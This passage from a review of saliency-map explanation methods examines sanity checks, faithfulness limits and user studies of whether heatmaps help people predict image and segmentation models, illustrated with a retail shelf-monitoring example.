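*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to models that draw boxes. Segmentation models are harder to test because Seg-Grad-CAM usually explains the pixels in the mask, and a model with random weights produces a different mask. Unless the tester keeps the original pixels, the heatmap will change simply because it explains a different region. Even a method that only copied the mask would pass easily, since randomizing the weights changes the mask. Grad-CAM's success with classifiers is therefore only weak evidence for Seg-Grad-CAM.

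Deletion tests check faithfulness more directly. A program hides parts of an image, starting with the most strongly highlighted, and records how fast the model's score falls. A steep fall suggests that the highlighted parts matter to the model. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that the result depends on the size of the hidden parts, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the score of the predicted class or the correct one.

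### Seven heatmaps for one prediction

Different methods can also give different pictures of the same model. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026) studied a U-Net that marks the tip of a fatigue crack in measurements of a metal surface. They applied Grad-CAM and six related methods to a single prediction and got seven markedly different heatmaps. The differences were larger than those known from classification. Even within one method, the heatmap changed with the layer used and the score being explained.

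They then scored the methods on four properties:

- correctness, their word for faithfulness
- completeness
- continuity, which means that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the heatmap
- compactness, which refers to the size of the highlighted area.

In the crack study, the four methods that use gradients, including Grad-CAM, did better than the other three on every measure except continuity, where there was little difference. Score-CAM, one of the other three, seemed unsuitable for this model. *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, by Somani and Prasad, compares methods for classifiers and reports that Score-CAM produces sharp maps with high fidelity. So a retailer cannot choose a method by its reputation with classifiers, and the crack study's scores apply to only one model and one task.

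The employee in the drinks aisle would see only one of the seven heatmaps, with no sign that the other six highlight other places.

Talies and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM gave different heatmaps for two models with similar predictions. It highlighted the path of the crack for a plain U-Net, where the measurements often contain errors, and the area ahead of the crack tip for a model trained differently, where theory predicts high stress. A specialist in fracture mechanics can tell from this which model to prefer. Store staff know their shelves about as well as such specialists know cracks, and might realise that a price rail is a poor reason to report a gap. But knowing the shelves helps only if the heatmap is faithful, and does not help staff judge whether it is.

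### Heatmaps that miss part of the object

A heatmap can cover the object well and still be wrong about the model. This is easy to overlook in segmentation, where the outline is already there for comparison. Somani and Prasad compared object masks with heatmaps from nine methods, all explaining a classifier rather than a segmentation model. On PASCAL VOC, the average overlap with the masks (IoU) ranged from 0.40 to 0.71. For a photograph of an aeroplane, the heatmap covered the wings but left out much of the body. The methods also disagreed with each other. The overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME, which highlights whole patches of an image, was often below 0.4.

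Some of their figures are hard to reconcile. They report an average IoU of 0.70 between Grad-CAM's heatmaps and the correct masks, but also report that the heatmaps cover only 50 to 60 percent of the object. IoU can never be higher than coverage when both are calculated from the same heatmaps and masks. The coverage figures used reference masks from Meta's SAM 2, which may explain part of the difference. The general finding that the heatmaps leave out parts of objects does not depend on the exact numbers.

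Somani and Prasad emphasise that a heatmap that misses part of an object may still be faithful to the model. If the classifier can recognise an aeroplane from its wings alone, a heatmap that also highlighted the body would fit the outline better but describe the model less accurately. Overlap with the object therefore measures how plausible a heatmap looks, not how faithfully it describes the model. A viewer learns from high overlap only that the heatmap resembles the object, which they can already see from the mask or the image itself.

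A faithful heatmap for a segmentation model can also leave out part of an object, even though the model has to label all of it. The model may label the smooth middle of the lemonade gap "empty shelf" because of the shadow at the back and the bottles on either side. A faithful heatmap would then be warm around the edges and cold in the middle. An employee might take this for a fault, and Mohseni's raters would probably have marked the heatmap down for the missing part.

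Explanation methods can also agree with each other without being faithful to the model. Several methods that all respond to edges will highlight the same edges, whether or not the model depends on them. Somani and Prasad treat agreement only as a sign of stability.

### Blurred footage

Shops may blur camera footage to protect privacy, and blur can move a heatmap. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a man and a fish. Grad-CAM's heatmap for "fish" highlighted the fish in the sharp version but the man in a moderately blurred version. The correlation between the two heatmaps was −0.31.

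Training the model on blurred images raised its confidence in "fish" from 39 to 94 percent, but the correlation rose only to 0.17. So a shop could fix its model's accuracy on blurred footage and still show misplaced heatmaps. Colour shifts moved the heatmaps less than blur did. In pilot tests, changes in brightness and contrast had very weak effects.

To correct the drift, Zhang and colleagues trained a new model to give the right label for a blurred image and also to produce a heatmap close to the one that an ordinary model gives for the sharp version. Training minimises

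total loss = label error + ω × heatmap error,

where ω sets how much the heatmap counts. A further version also estimates how blurred the image is.

In the first of two user studies, 32 people marked the most important squares on sharp photographs and then rated three heatmaps for a version of each photograph. On blurred images, the corrected heatmaps averaged between 6.0 and 7.2 out of 10, depending on the blur, and the drifted ones between 3.1 and 5.0. Heatmaps from the sharp images averaged 7.8.

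In the second study, 155 participants saw an image with a suggested label and one heatmap, then stated how likely each of ten labels was. With weak blur, they chose the wrong label in 9.5 percent of trials with corrected heatmaps and 18.2 percent with drifted ones. With strong blur, they were right about 80 percent of the time, and the kind of heatmap made no clear difference. They still rated the corrected heatmaps as more helpful (0.60 versus −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3).

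Some participants trusted a heatmap because they had no other information. One thought a drifted heatmap made the picture clearer, then saw the sharp version and realised the heatmap was in the wrong place. Another said a correct heatmap focused on the wrong thing, but changed their mind when they saw the dog. An employee looking at a blurred alert is in much the same position, but may have no sharp version to check afterwards.

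The participants had to recognise objects, not predict what the model would do, so the study did not measure how well they understood the model. Every group had a heatmap, so the results do not show that a corrected heatmap is better than none.

The word "faithful" in the paper's title is also a problem. Zhang and colleagues score a heatmap by its correlation with an ordinary model's heatmap for the sharp image, which they assume to be correct. But they acknowledge that drifted heatmaps reflect the ordinary models' reasoning. If a model given a blurred image uses the man to predict "fish", the heatmap on the man is faithful even though it looks wrong. The corrected heatmaps come from the new model's gradients, so the training may have changed what that model depends on, but a correlation with another model's heatmap cannot confirm this.

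People can also manipulate explanations. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites research in which changes too small to see altered an image's saliency map, and Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could make an unfair model look fair by changing its explanations. A store that gets its model and its heatmaps from the same company has little chance of noticing such manipulation.

### The heatmap that a person would have drawn

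Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, describe mathematically what people conclude from a saliency map. Their theory assumes that people who see no explanation expect a model to decide as they would. In the theory, people who see a saliency map compare it with the one they would have drawn for each possible label, and the closer the match, the more they believe the model chose that label.

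In symbols, if c is a label and e is the heatmap, a person's belief after seeing the heatmap is

P(c | e) = p(e | c) × P(c) ÷ Σ p(e | c′) × P(c′),

where P(c) is the belief beforehand and the sum runs over all the labels under consideration. The comparison enters through

p(e | c) = λ × exp(−λ(1 − s)).

Here s is the similarity between the heatmap on the screen and the one the person would have drawn for c, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The number λ determines how quickly a poor match reduces belief.

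Suppose an employee looks at a dark patch on the shelf and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the model will label it "empty shelf" rather than "bottle". The heatmap has a similarity of 0.3 to the one the employee would draw for "empty shelf" and 0.8 to the one for "bottle". If λ is 4, seeing the heatmap multiplies the employee's odds of "bottle" by exp(4 × (0.8 − 0.3)), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 to about 1.85, a probability of 65 percent.

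To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, 59 of which a classifier had mislabelled. Participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had given. In the final sample, 41 people saw only the photographs and 46 also saw heatmaps, while others drew the regions they considered important for each label. Without heatmaps, participants guessed that the classifier had given the correct label in 73 percent of trials. Heatmaps raised the share of accurate guesses by about 14 percentage points on photographs the classifier got wrong and lowered it by about 3 points on those it got right. The theory's predictions for individual photographs correlated strongly with participants' answers (0.86), although the researchers had chosen λ to fit those answers.

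A heatmap's effect in a shop depends on how often the model is wrong. With a model that is right 95 percent of the time, the same effects would change the share of accurate predictions by 0.05 × 14 − 0.95 × 3, a loss of about 2 points. This is only a rough calculation, because the 3-point effect is small and may be due to chance. Still, it shows how a heatmap could help in an experiment where the model is often wrong, yet do nothing useful in a shop where it is usually right.

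These formulas don't include what the model actually depended on, so a heatmap that matches the employee's own idea strengthens their belief by the same amount whether or not it is faithful. This may be a particular problem for segmentation, because many people asked to draw the important area for "empty shelf" would probably just outline the gap. A heatmap that resembles the mask would then match their drawing and confirm what they already believed. A PiPS display might do the same, because its patches all lie inside the mask.

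The theory does not rule out learning, because it treats each image separately, while staff can compare many alerts with the shelves. It predicts a group's average choice between two labels, not a particular employee's answer. Its similarity formula is only a simple approximation of how people compare pictures.

### What the numbers behind a heatmap leave open

A viewer who put all expectations aside and reasoned only from the numbers behind the heatmap would still face a limit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that assign each feature of an input, such as a pixel, a number for its contribution to the output. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

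- Completeness means that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image.
- Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the contribution that it would get on its own.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that scores features by measuring the effects of leaving them out in many combinations.

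The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the viewer is asking about. The family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the present input with different behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, for any contribution and any behaviour near the present input, some model has both. For example, suppose the only feature is the brightness of the price rail, which ranges from 0 to 2 and has a present value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Model A's score for "empty shelf" equals the brightness. Model B's score is three times the brightness up to 0.5, and 2 minus the brightness after that. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 1 at present, so completeness gives the rail a contribution of 1 − 0 = 1 in both. If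 the light improves and the brightness rises to 1.2, model A's score rises to 1.2 and model B's falls to 0.8, so nobody could have predicted the direction of the change from the contribution.

A contribution of zero can be misleading too. A model's score might fall as the brightness rises from 0, then return to its starting value when the brightness reaches 1. The rail's contribution would be zero even though a slight change in the light would change the score.

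Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of two success rates. Suppose somebody uses the contributions to decide which of two behaviours a model has. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of recognising each behaviour correctly, in the worst case over all models in the family. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, and no way of reading the contributions guarantees a better trade-off.

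This means that someone who sees a price rail in warm colors on a SHAP or Integrated Gradients heatmap cannot tell from it what would happen if the rail changed. Such heatmaps do give the right answer for a model that just adds up its features in fixed proportions, and other assumptions about the model could also make them informative. The theorem covers only methods with both properties, which excludes Seg-Grad-CAM because its values generally don't add up to a difference in score. The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, but covering a price rail is not a small change.

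The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on ordinary data. They tested whether explanation methods could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the feature mattered at all. On three collections of small images, every method they tried, including the plain gradient and LIME, was close to random guessing. However, they treated single pixels as features, and people in a shop don't ask about single pixels. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but these experiments are weak evidence about whole regions such as a price rail.

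*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit for features that carry the same information. If every gap in the training photographs has both a dark shadow and a bare price rail, one model may depend mostly on the shadow and an equally accurate one mostly on the rail. No ranking of the features can be faithful to each model, stay the same for both and avoid ties. After an update, the heatmaps might move from the shadow to the rail while the alerts remain just as good, and staff would have to learn to read the new heatmaps. Averaging over many models makes the ranking more stable, but it no longer places the shadow or the rail above the other.

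To find out what a model would do, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. This can take many runs. In their example, it takes roughly 20,000 to find out with over 90 percent sensitivity whether small changes to ten pixels affect the output, even if the output can't change faster than the pixels do. At a twentieth of a second per run, that is almost 17 minutes. Testing one particular change takes far fewer runs. To find out whether the model relies on the price rail to mark the lemonade gap, an employee can hold a strip of cardboard in front of the rail and see whether the red patch disappears. The model may react to the cardboard itself, so it helps to repeat the test with a strip in another colour.

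## Experiments on whether saliency maps help people predict a model

Covering the price rail with cardboard tests one thing about the model on one shelf. A heatmap would be more convenient if it let staff predict what the model will do on other shelves. Researchers have tested whether heatmaps help people predict what image classifiers will do, usually by showing heatmaps to some participants and not others.

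Müller's review of 68 user studies includes 47 that compared heatmaps with no explanation. Of these 47, 55.3 percent found a benefit, 70.2 percent found no effect and 29.8 percent found harm. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one study can have several outcomes, for instance with different kinds of heatmap. In the first of three experiments in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), three of the six methods clearly helped people and the other three did not, so Müller lists the experiment under both "benefit" and "no effect".

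The shares also don't reflect how large each effect was. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that people correctly predicted a classifier's output 60.7 percent of the time with heatmaps and 55.1 percent without. This 5.6-point gain counts as a benefit, just as a 20-point gain would. Müller advises against reading too much into the percentages and looks instead at what the participants had to do.

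The task mattered more than the kind of heatmap. Heatmaps helped most reliably when people had to notice that a model was biased, for example that it relied on the background instead of the object. They did not help people understand why a model confuses two similar classes. Müller explains this by the fact that heatmaps only show location. A heatmap can show whether a shelf monitor relies on the gap or on the price rail, but not why it mistakes lemonade for the sugar-free version in a nearly identical bottle, because the heatmap would probably highlight the label either way.

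Heatmaps also tended to be more helpful for judging or predicting the model when its output was wrong than when it was right, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. When the output was right, heatmaps often made no difference or made people do worse.

In a search that ended in February 2024, Müller looked for studies of classification and related tasks, such as object detection and answering questions about pictures. None of the 68 entries in the review's list mentions a segmentation model. In at least 62 percent of the studies the participants were laypeople, mostly online workers, so the findings are more relevant to shops than findings from radiologists or engineers would be. But only about half of the studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance, and Müller did not exclude any for weak methods, so the details of the better experiments are more informative than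 the overall count.

### Noticing that a model depends on the wrong thing

Colin and colleagues recruited online workers for three experiments, and about 240 people in each passed the checks for careful participation. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with a classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new images. Some people also saw heatmaps with the five images, all made by the same method. Others saw no heatmaps. A third group saw maps of visually conspicuous areas, which a program had computed without using the classifier. The researchers included this group to test whether any colourful picture would make people pay more attention.

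Participants saw no heatmaps for the seven new images, although they could look back at the earlier ones. Colin and colleagues withheld the new heatmaps so they wouldn't give away the label. This precaution would matter even more for segmentation, because a participant asked to draw the expected mask could score well by tracing the heatmap without understanding the model.

In the first experiment, the classifier had to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong on half of the images, so someone who just named the animal would have predicted its label correctly only half the time. The second experiment used leaves from two plant families that most people cannot tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused, and half of its labels were again wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct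 predictions, averaged over the three rounds, for some of the groups.

| Heatmaps during learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Conspicuous areas only | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image.)

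With Grad-CAM heatmaps, people predicted the husky classifier's output about 21 percentage points more accurately than without heatmaps. This is one of the strongest results in favour of heatmaps, and the participants were laypeople who spent less than ten minutes on the task. Maps of conspicuous areas did not have this effect, so attention alone does not explain the gain.

A shelf monitor that depends on the price rail is like the husky classifier in that both rely on something outside the object, which anyone can recognise once they know where to look. But snow can fill most of a photograph, so the heatmap for a classifier that relies on snow can lie almost entirely off the animal. A segmentation heatmap would more likely cover both the gap on the shelf and a strip of the rail. The employee would have to notice the strip and realise that it matters, which is harder than seeing that a heatmap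 has missed the dog.

A smaller experiment had a much worse result. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom. For one network the caption always matched the photograph, and for another it was random. They then ran each network on photographs without captions, because a network that relied on the captions would do badly on these.

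Fifty online workers then looked at heatmaps for one of these two networks. In each of six tasks, they saw four images with their heatmaps and rated how important the photograph and the caption were to the model. They correctly identified the more important one 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right. For cabs, both networks depended mainly on the photograph, but people who saw heatmaps from the network with matching captions thought the caption mattered more. The experiment used two kinds of heatmap, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and whenever one led people to the right answer, the other did not.

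One likely reason people could spot the snow but not the role of the captions is that Colin's participants also saw the classifier's labels. If they suspected that the classifier relied on the snow, they could check whether it had called a husky in the snow a wolf. Kim's participants had to work out what mattered from the images and heatmaps alone. Letters also have sharp edges, which some heatmaps highlight whether or not the model uses them, as the edge detector in the previous section suggests.

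Staff are in a better position than Kim's participants because they see which alerts are wrong. But a bottle above a printed price label is similar to the captioned photographs in Kim's experiment, so a heatmap probably won't show a manager whether the model recognises the lemonade by the bottle or by the label.

Other studies in Müller's review fall between these two results. In two of them, people decided whether to recommend a model for sale. Heatmaps made them less willing to recommend a biased model and more willing to recommend a sound one, but they did not reject the biased model entirely. One of the two studies also tested other faults, and heatmaps did not help when the training images had wrong labels, part of the network had been reset, or the model was given images unlike those in training. In these cases people tended to ignore the heatmaps and judge the model by the labels it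 gave. Images unlike those in training would be common in shops, where packaging changes often and a promotion can alter a whole aisle.

Professional developers told interviewers that heatmaps helped them find faults, but even they tended to stop searching once they had found an apparent problem in a few examples. A store manager who sees a heatmap highlighting the price rail could likewise stop there and miss that the model also fails in dim light.

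### Errors between things that look alike

In the fox experiment, no kind of heatmap significantly improved people's accuracy compared with seeing no heatmap. The Grad-CAM group scored 6 points lower than the group without heatmaps, although this could be due to chance. Grad-CAM had been the most useful method for huskies and wolves, so a method that helps people with one kind of error may not help with another.

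Colin and colleagues suggest that people knew which parts of an image the classifier used but not which features in those parts it relied on. They tested this by comparing the highlighted areas of the two classes in each experiment, using a formula that approximates human judgements of similarity. The more alike these areas were, the less the heatmaps helped. This fits the explanation, but there were only three pairs of classes, so other differences between the experiments could have produced the same pattern.

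A later study in Müller's review casts some doubt on it. The researchers, some of whom had worked on the first study, used the same kinds of task and added example images to show what the model had recognised in the highlighted areas. The examples made the explanations more useful for detecting the bias and for the leaves, but not for the foxes. If people had lacked only this information, the examples should have helped with the foxes too. Perhaps the examples for the two foxes looked too similar to each other, or perhaps the classifier used differences that people cannot easily see.

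In a shop, a model probably confuses similar products more often than it relies only on the background. The fox results give little reason to think a heatmap would help staff predict which near-identical products the model will confuse.

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, found that heatmaps can even make people worse at understanding a classifier's errors. Each of 150 online workers saw a photograph with its correct label, learned that a computer had labelled it as something else, and had to pick that wrong label from five options. The other four came at random from the 1,000 labels the classifier could give. Some participants also saw five visual explanations of the error: a Grad-CAM heatmap, a SmoothGrad heatmap and three versions of the photograph in which black masks hid all but the most important 20, 40 or 50 percent.

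In the first experiment, people picked the right option 73 percent of the time with these explanations and 81 percent without. The comparison was not quite fair, because the two conditions used different photographs and most workers took part in both. In the second, Shen and Huang used the same 200 photographs in both conditions and kept the two groups of workers separate. People again did worse with explanations, picking the right option 63 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent without.

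They also sorted the errors by their probable cause. These are the results of the second experiment:

| Probable cause of the error | Photographs | Correct with explanations | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object looks like something else | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| The model went by the surroundings | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The model chose another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| The model used only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
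| The "correct" label was itself wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, and the others were not.

People scored high without explanations because, with four random options on the list, they could often find the answer by choosing the option that most resembled the photograph. This required no knowledge of the model. Five extra images, some mostly black, could easily distract them. The experiment therefore shows that the heatmaps did not give people enough insight to make up for any distraction, but not that people understood the model better without heatmaps.

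The second row of the table seems to contradict the husky experiment, in which heatmaps helped people notice that a model relied on the surroundings, but the tasks were different. The husky classifier had one bias, which people could learn from fifteen images. Shen and Huang's workers had a different problem to solve each time. In one case the classifier had labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although there was no curtain in the picture, and knowing this does not help anyone with the next photograph, which might show a street.

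Staff who check alerts from the same camera every day are more like the people in the husky experiment, while a shopper at a self-checkout is more like Shen and Huang's workers. The results suggest that the shopper would learn more from a plain picture than from the same picture with several heatmaps. They do not show how a single heatmap would affect this, and Shen and Huang point out that the five explanations may have interfered with one another.

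### Faster learning or better predictions

People knew less about the images beforehand in the leaf experiment than in the others. Heatmaps helped, but their advantage shrank between the first and third rounds. In the first round, people with plain gradient heatmaps were right 83.2 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for people without heatmaps. By the third round, the scores were 82.4 and 78.6 percent, because the group without heatmaps had improved by looking at more examples. The Grad-CAM group's lead also shrank, from about 12 points to 4.

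With huskies and wolves, the group without heatmaps did not catch up. The Grad-CAM group led by 22 points in the first round, 20 in the second and 21 in the third. The people without heatmaps may have kept looking at the animals, in which case more examples would not have helped them much.

Each group had only about 30 people, who predicted seven labels per round, so the changes between rounds are uncertain. Still, they suggest two uses for heatmaps in a shop. If staff would learn how the model behaves anyway, a heatmap may save them a few days. If they are looking in the wrong place, for instance at the gap when the price rail matters, it may show them something they would otherwise have missed. The participants did not have the weeks that staff have to learn, and those without heatmaps might have discovered the snow eventually.

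Colin and colleagues summarise such results by dividing the accuracy of people who learned with heatmaps by that of people who learned without:

utility = accuracy with heatmaps ÷ accuracy without heatmaps.

For Grad-CAM in the third husky round, the utility is 84.1 ÷ 62.9 = 1.34. This ratio makes methods easy to compare, but it does not show how accurate people were overall. A rise in accuracy from 30 to 40 percent would give nearly the same utility, although people would still be wrong more often than right.

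Something similar happened with some of the images in Alqaraawi's study. Its 64 participants had to predict whether a classifier would recognise the cat or horse in a photograph. To help them, the study showed them twelve similar photographs with the classifier's results, of which six were correct, three were misses and three were false alarms. Half also saw heatmaps for these examples, but nobody saw one for the photograph they had to judge. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output back through the network and divides it among the pixels. Participants earned 50 pence for every correct prediction on top of their fee.

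Participants made predictions for 14 photographs, so 60.7 percent accuracy with heatmaps and 55.1 percent without them mean an average of 8.5 and 7.7 correct answers. The average participant earned about 40 pence more with heatmaps. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Heatmaps did not make people more confident. Some participants also saw the classifier's numerical scores for the examples, which made no significant difference.

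Participants predicted that the classifier would be right on 67.3 percent of the photographs, but Alqaraawi and colleagues had chosen a set on which it was right only 42.9 percent of the time. Across all participants, predictions were correct for 79.4 percent of the animals that the classifier recognised, 46.9 percent of its false alarms and 36.7 percent of its misses. These figures match the theory of Yang and colleagues that people expect a model to decide as they would.

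In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give higher figures for the errors, 49.2 percent for false alarms and 43.8 percent for misses, apparently for the participants with heatmaps. If so, the participants without heatmaps must have been right about 45 percent of the false alarms and 30 percent of the misses. Both groups would have done equally well on the animals the classifier recognised, so almost all of the heatmaps' benefit would come from predicting its errors, especially its misses. Perhaps people learned from the heatmaps which parts of a horse the classifier needed, and noticed when those parts were hidden. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design does not allow firm conclusions about different kinds of error, because they did not fully balance the order of the photographs and included none in which the classifier correctly found no animal.

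Of the model's errors, people were worst at predicting misses, which trigger no alert in a shop. Even if heatmaps did raise accuracy from 30 to 44 percent, that is still below the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. The heatmaps for the example misses were of little use because they usually highlighted almost nothing.

The heatmaps did change what people looked for. Participants also listed features that they thought the classifier was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 84 percent of these were parts of the scene that a heatmap could highlight, such as legs, ears or a saddle. Without heatmaps, the share was 55 percent, and people more often mentioned the colours or the background in general. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that heatmaps may distract people from properties that have no particular location, such as brightness or contrast. In a shop, if a shelf monitor fails whenever the cooler light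 flickers, staff who see heatmaps highlighting bottles and rails may take longer to suspect the light.

The participants had a technical background, though not necessarily in machine learning. They had up to 40 minutes and a financial incentive to think carefully. Store staff know their shelves much better than these participants knew the classifier's photographs, but that knowledge could make staff more likely to expect the model to identify the same things they do.

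### Choosing between kinds of heatmap

Someone has to choose which kind of heatmap a commercial shelf monitor will show staff. Kares and colleagues tested whether users' opinions or computed scores are a good basis for that choice. Each participant used either Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of twelve classes, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps and estimated what percentage of the class's images the classifier would label correctly. They then judged six more images of the class one by one.

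The estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points on average with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. Grad-CAM was significantly better than both, but in judging single images it was significantly better only than LIME. Trust in the classifier was about 3.2 out of 5 in all three groups, and satisfaction with the heatmaps was about 3.9. If a retailer let staff choose the heatmap they liked best, it would probably learn nothing about which one helps them predict the model.

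Before collecting data, the researchers registered the hypothesis that Guided Backpropagation would do best, because they believed people perceive edges more readily than surfaces. They later withdrew it after finding that the literature on this was more mixed than they had thought.

Guided Backpropagation did best on four of seven computed scores, including a deletion test of faithfulness, but its heatmaps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise its excellent scores even though Grad-CAM would serve users better. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, deletion scores also failed to predict which heatmaps helped people, and the most faithful methods by this measure were among the least useful. Kares and colleagues found that better deletion scores went with better estimates for two of their three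 methods, but better results on several other scores went with worse estimates.

Faithfulness may still matter despite these results, because deletion tests measure it imperfectly and a heatmap can be faithful but too detailed for people to use. The study also doesn't show that Grad-CAM is the best choice in general. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did slightly better in Colin's leaf experiment.

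Kares and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so they cannot say whether any of the three methods helped. This also makes the 37 percent error rate with Grad-CAM hard to interpret. If the classifier was right on three quarters of the images, for example, someone who ignored the heatmaps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong only 25 percent of the time. A test with store staff would need a group without heatmaps, and the results should include the score people could reach by always giving the same answer.

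### Whether people can read the picture

Some of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from how it was displayed. Kares and colleagues laid its colours over a clearly visible photograph. The photograph was only faint under the LIME heatmaps, and the Guided Backpropagation heatmaps had no photograph underneath. All participants also saw the original photograph above the heatmap, but the LIME and Guided Backpropagation groups had to match the two pictures in their heads. This would be harder on a small tablet in a shop aisle.

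Other studies have varied the display and found small effects. Müller describes one in which radiologists looked for bone fractures. The more experienced radiologists did better with finely detailed heatmaps than with coarse ones. The less experienced did better with ordinary heatmap colours than with a scheme in which red and blue stood for the presence or absence of a fracture. In another study, it made no difference whether the unimportant areas were blurred or the important ones coloured. The radiologists were diagnosing fractures, not predicting a model, so their results are more informative about legibility than about comprehension.

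*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) presents a method that divides a photograph into shapes, such as circles and elongated regions, and estimates how much each shape contributed to a classifier's output. In the user study, 43 people had to name the object in photographs where an explanation method determined which parts stayed visible. They were right 89.7 percent of the time with MorphoSHAP, 91.7 percent with Grad-CAM, and 85.6 and 81.6 percent with two other methods. MorphoSHAP was the fastest, with a median of 6.78 seconds per image.

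Prabhakaran and colleagues call this task forward simulation, but participants named the object instead of predicting the classifier's output, as Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition requires. If the husky classifier labeled a wolf "husky" because of the background, someone who understood the classifier would answer "husky", and this task would count the answer as a mistake.

The task can penalise a faithful explanation. If only the background affected the label, a faithful method would leave the background visible and hide the wolf, so nobody could name it. A method that wrongly highlighted the wolf, or one that hid nothing, would get a nearly perfect score. Correct answers show that the picture is legible, which is useful to know before putting it on a tablet, but not that people know anything about the model.

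The participants also chose which explanation they found most interpretable. They picked MorphoSHAP in 60.1 percent of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2 percent, although they had named slightly more objects correctly with Grad-CAM.

For segmentation, a test that asks people to name the object shown in an explanation would be almost worthless. A program could cut out each object along its mask and present the cut-out as an explanation. People would recognise a bottle every time, but they still would not know whether the model will find the same bottle after someone moves it in front of a different price rail.

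## Experiments on trust and reliance

Someone who understands a model can still use it badly, for instance by accepting an alert without checking it because the shop is busy. Experiments on reliance therefore record what people do with a model's output. Agreement with the model is the easiest to count, but more agreement does not always mean better decisions.

Suppose a worker checks 100 shelf alerts without explanations and a similar 100 with them. In each batch, 80 alerts are right.

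| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right alerts accepted | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong alerts accepted | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| All alerts accepted | 80 | 96 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | 12.5% | 2.5% |

The worker decides correctly by accepting a right alert or rejecting a wrong one. The worker makes 70 + 10 = 80 correct decisions without explanations and 78 + 2 = 80 with them. A vendor could truthfully advertise that explanations raised acceptance from 80 to 96 percent, even though the number of correct decisions did not change.

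With explanations, the worker overlooks 2 gaps instead of 10 but walks to 18 full shelves instead of 10. This is an improvement if an empty shelf costs the store more than a wasted walk. But the store could get this improvement without explanations, because a worker who accepts every alert is also right 80 times, with no overlooked gaps and 20 wasted walks.

### Judging a classifier's labels

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay users and 11 machine learning experts to decide whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence score. Before each question, they saw a short definition of the label and three sample photographs.

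One group got nothing more. Two groups also saw saliency maps, made either by Grad-CAM or by Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the areas that best preserve the classifier's score. A fourth group saw a map of the most conspicuous object, made by a separate program that did not use the classifier. The last group saw the three training photographs with the same label that were most similar to the new one, as measured inside the classifier.

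About half of the lay users judged everyday photographs from 1,000 classes, and the others judged 120 breeds of dog. In both cases the classifier was right on only a third of the photographs. Another third were ordinary photographs that it had mislabelled. The rest were adversarial, which means that the researchers had altered them slightly to make the classifier fail. These are the percentages of correct judgements by lay users:

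| Shown besides the label and confidence score | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Most conspicuous object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

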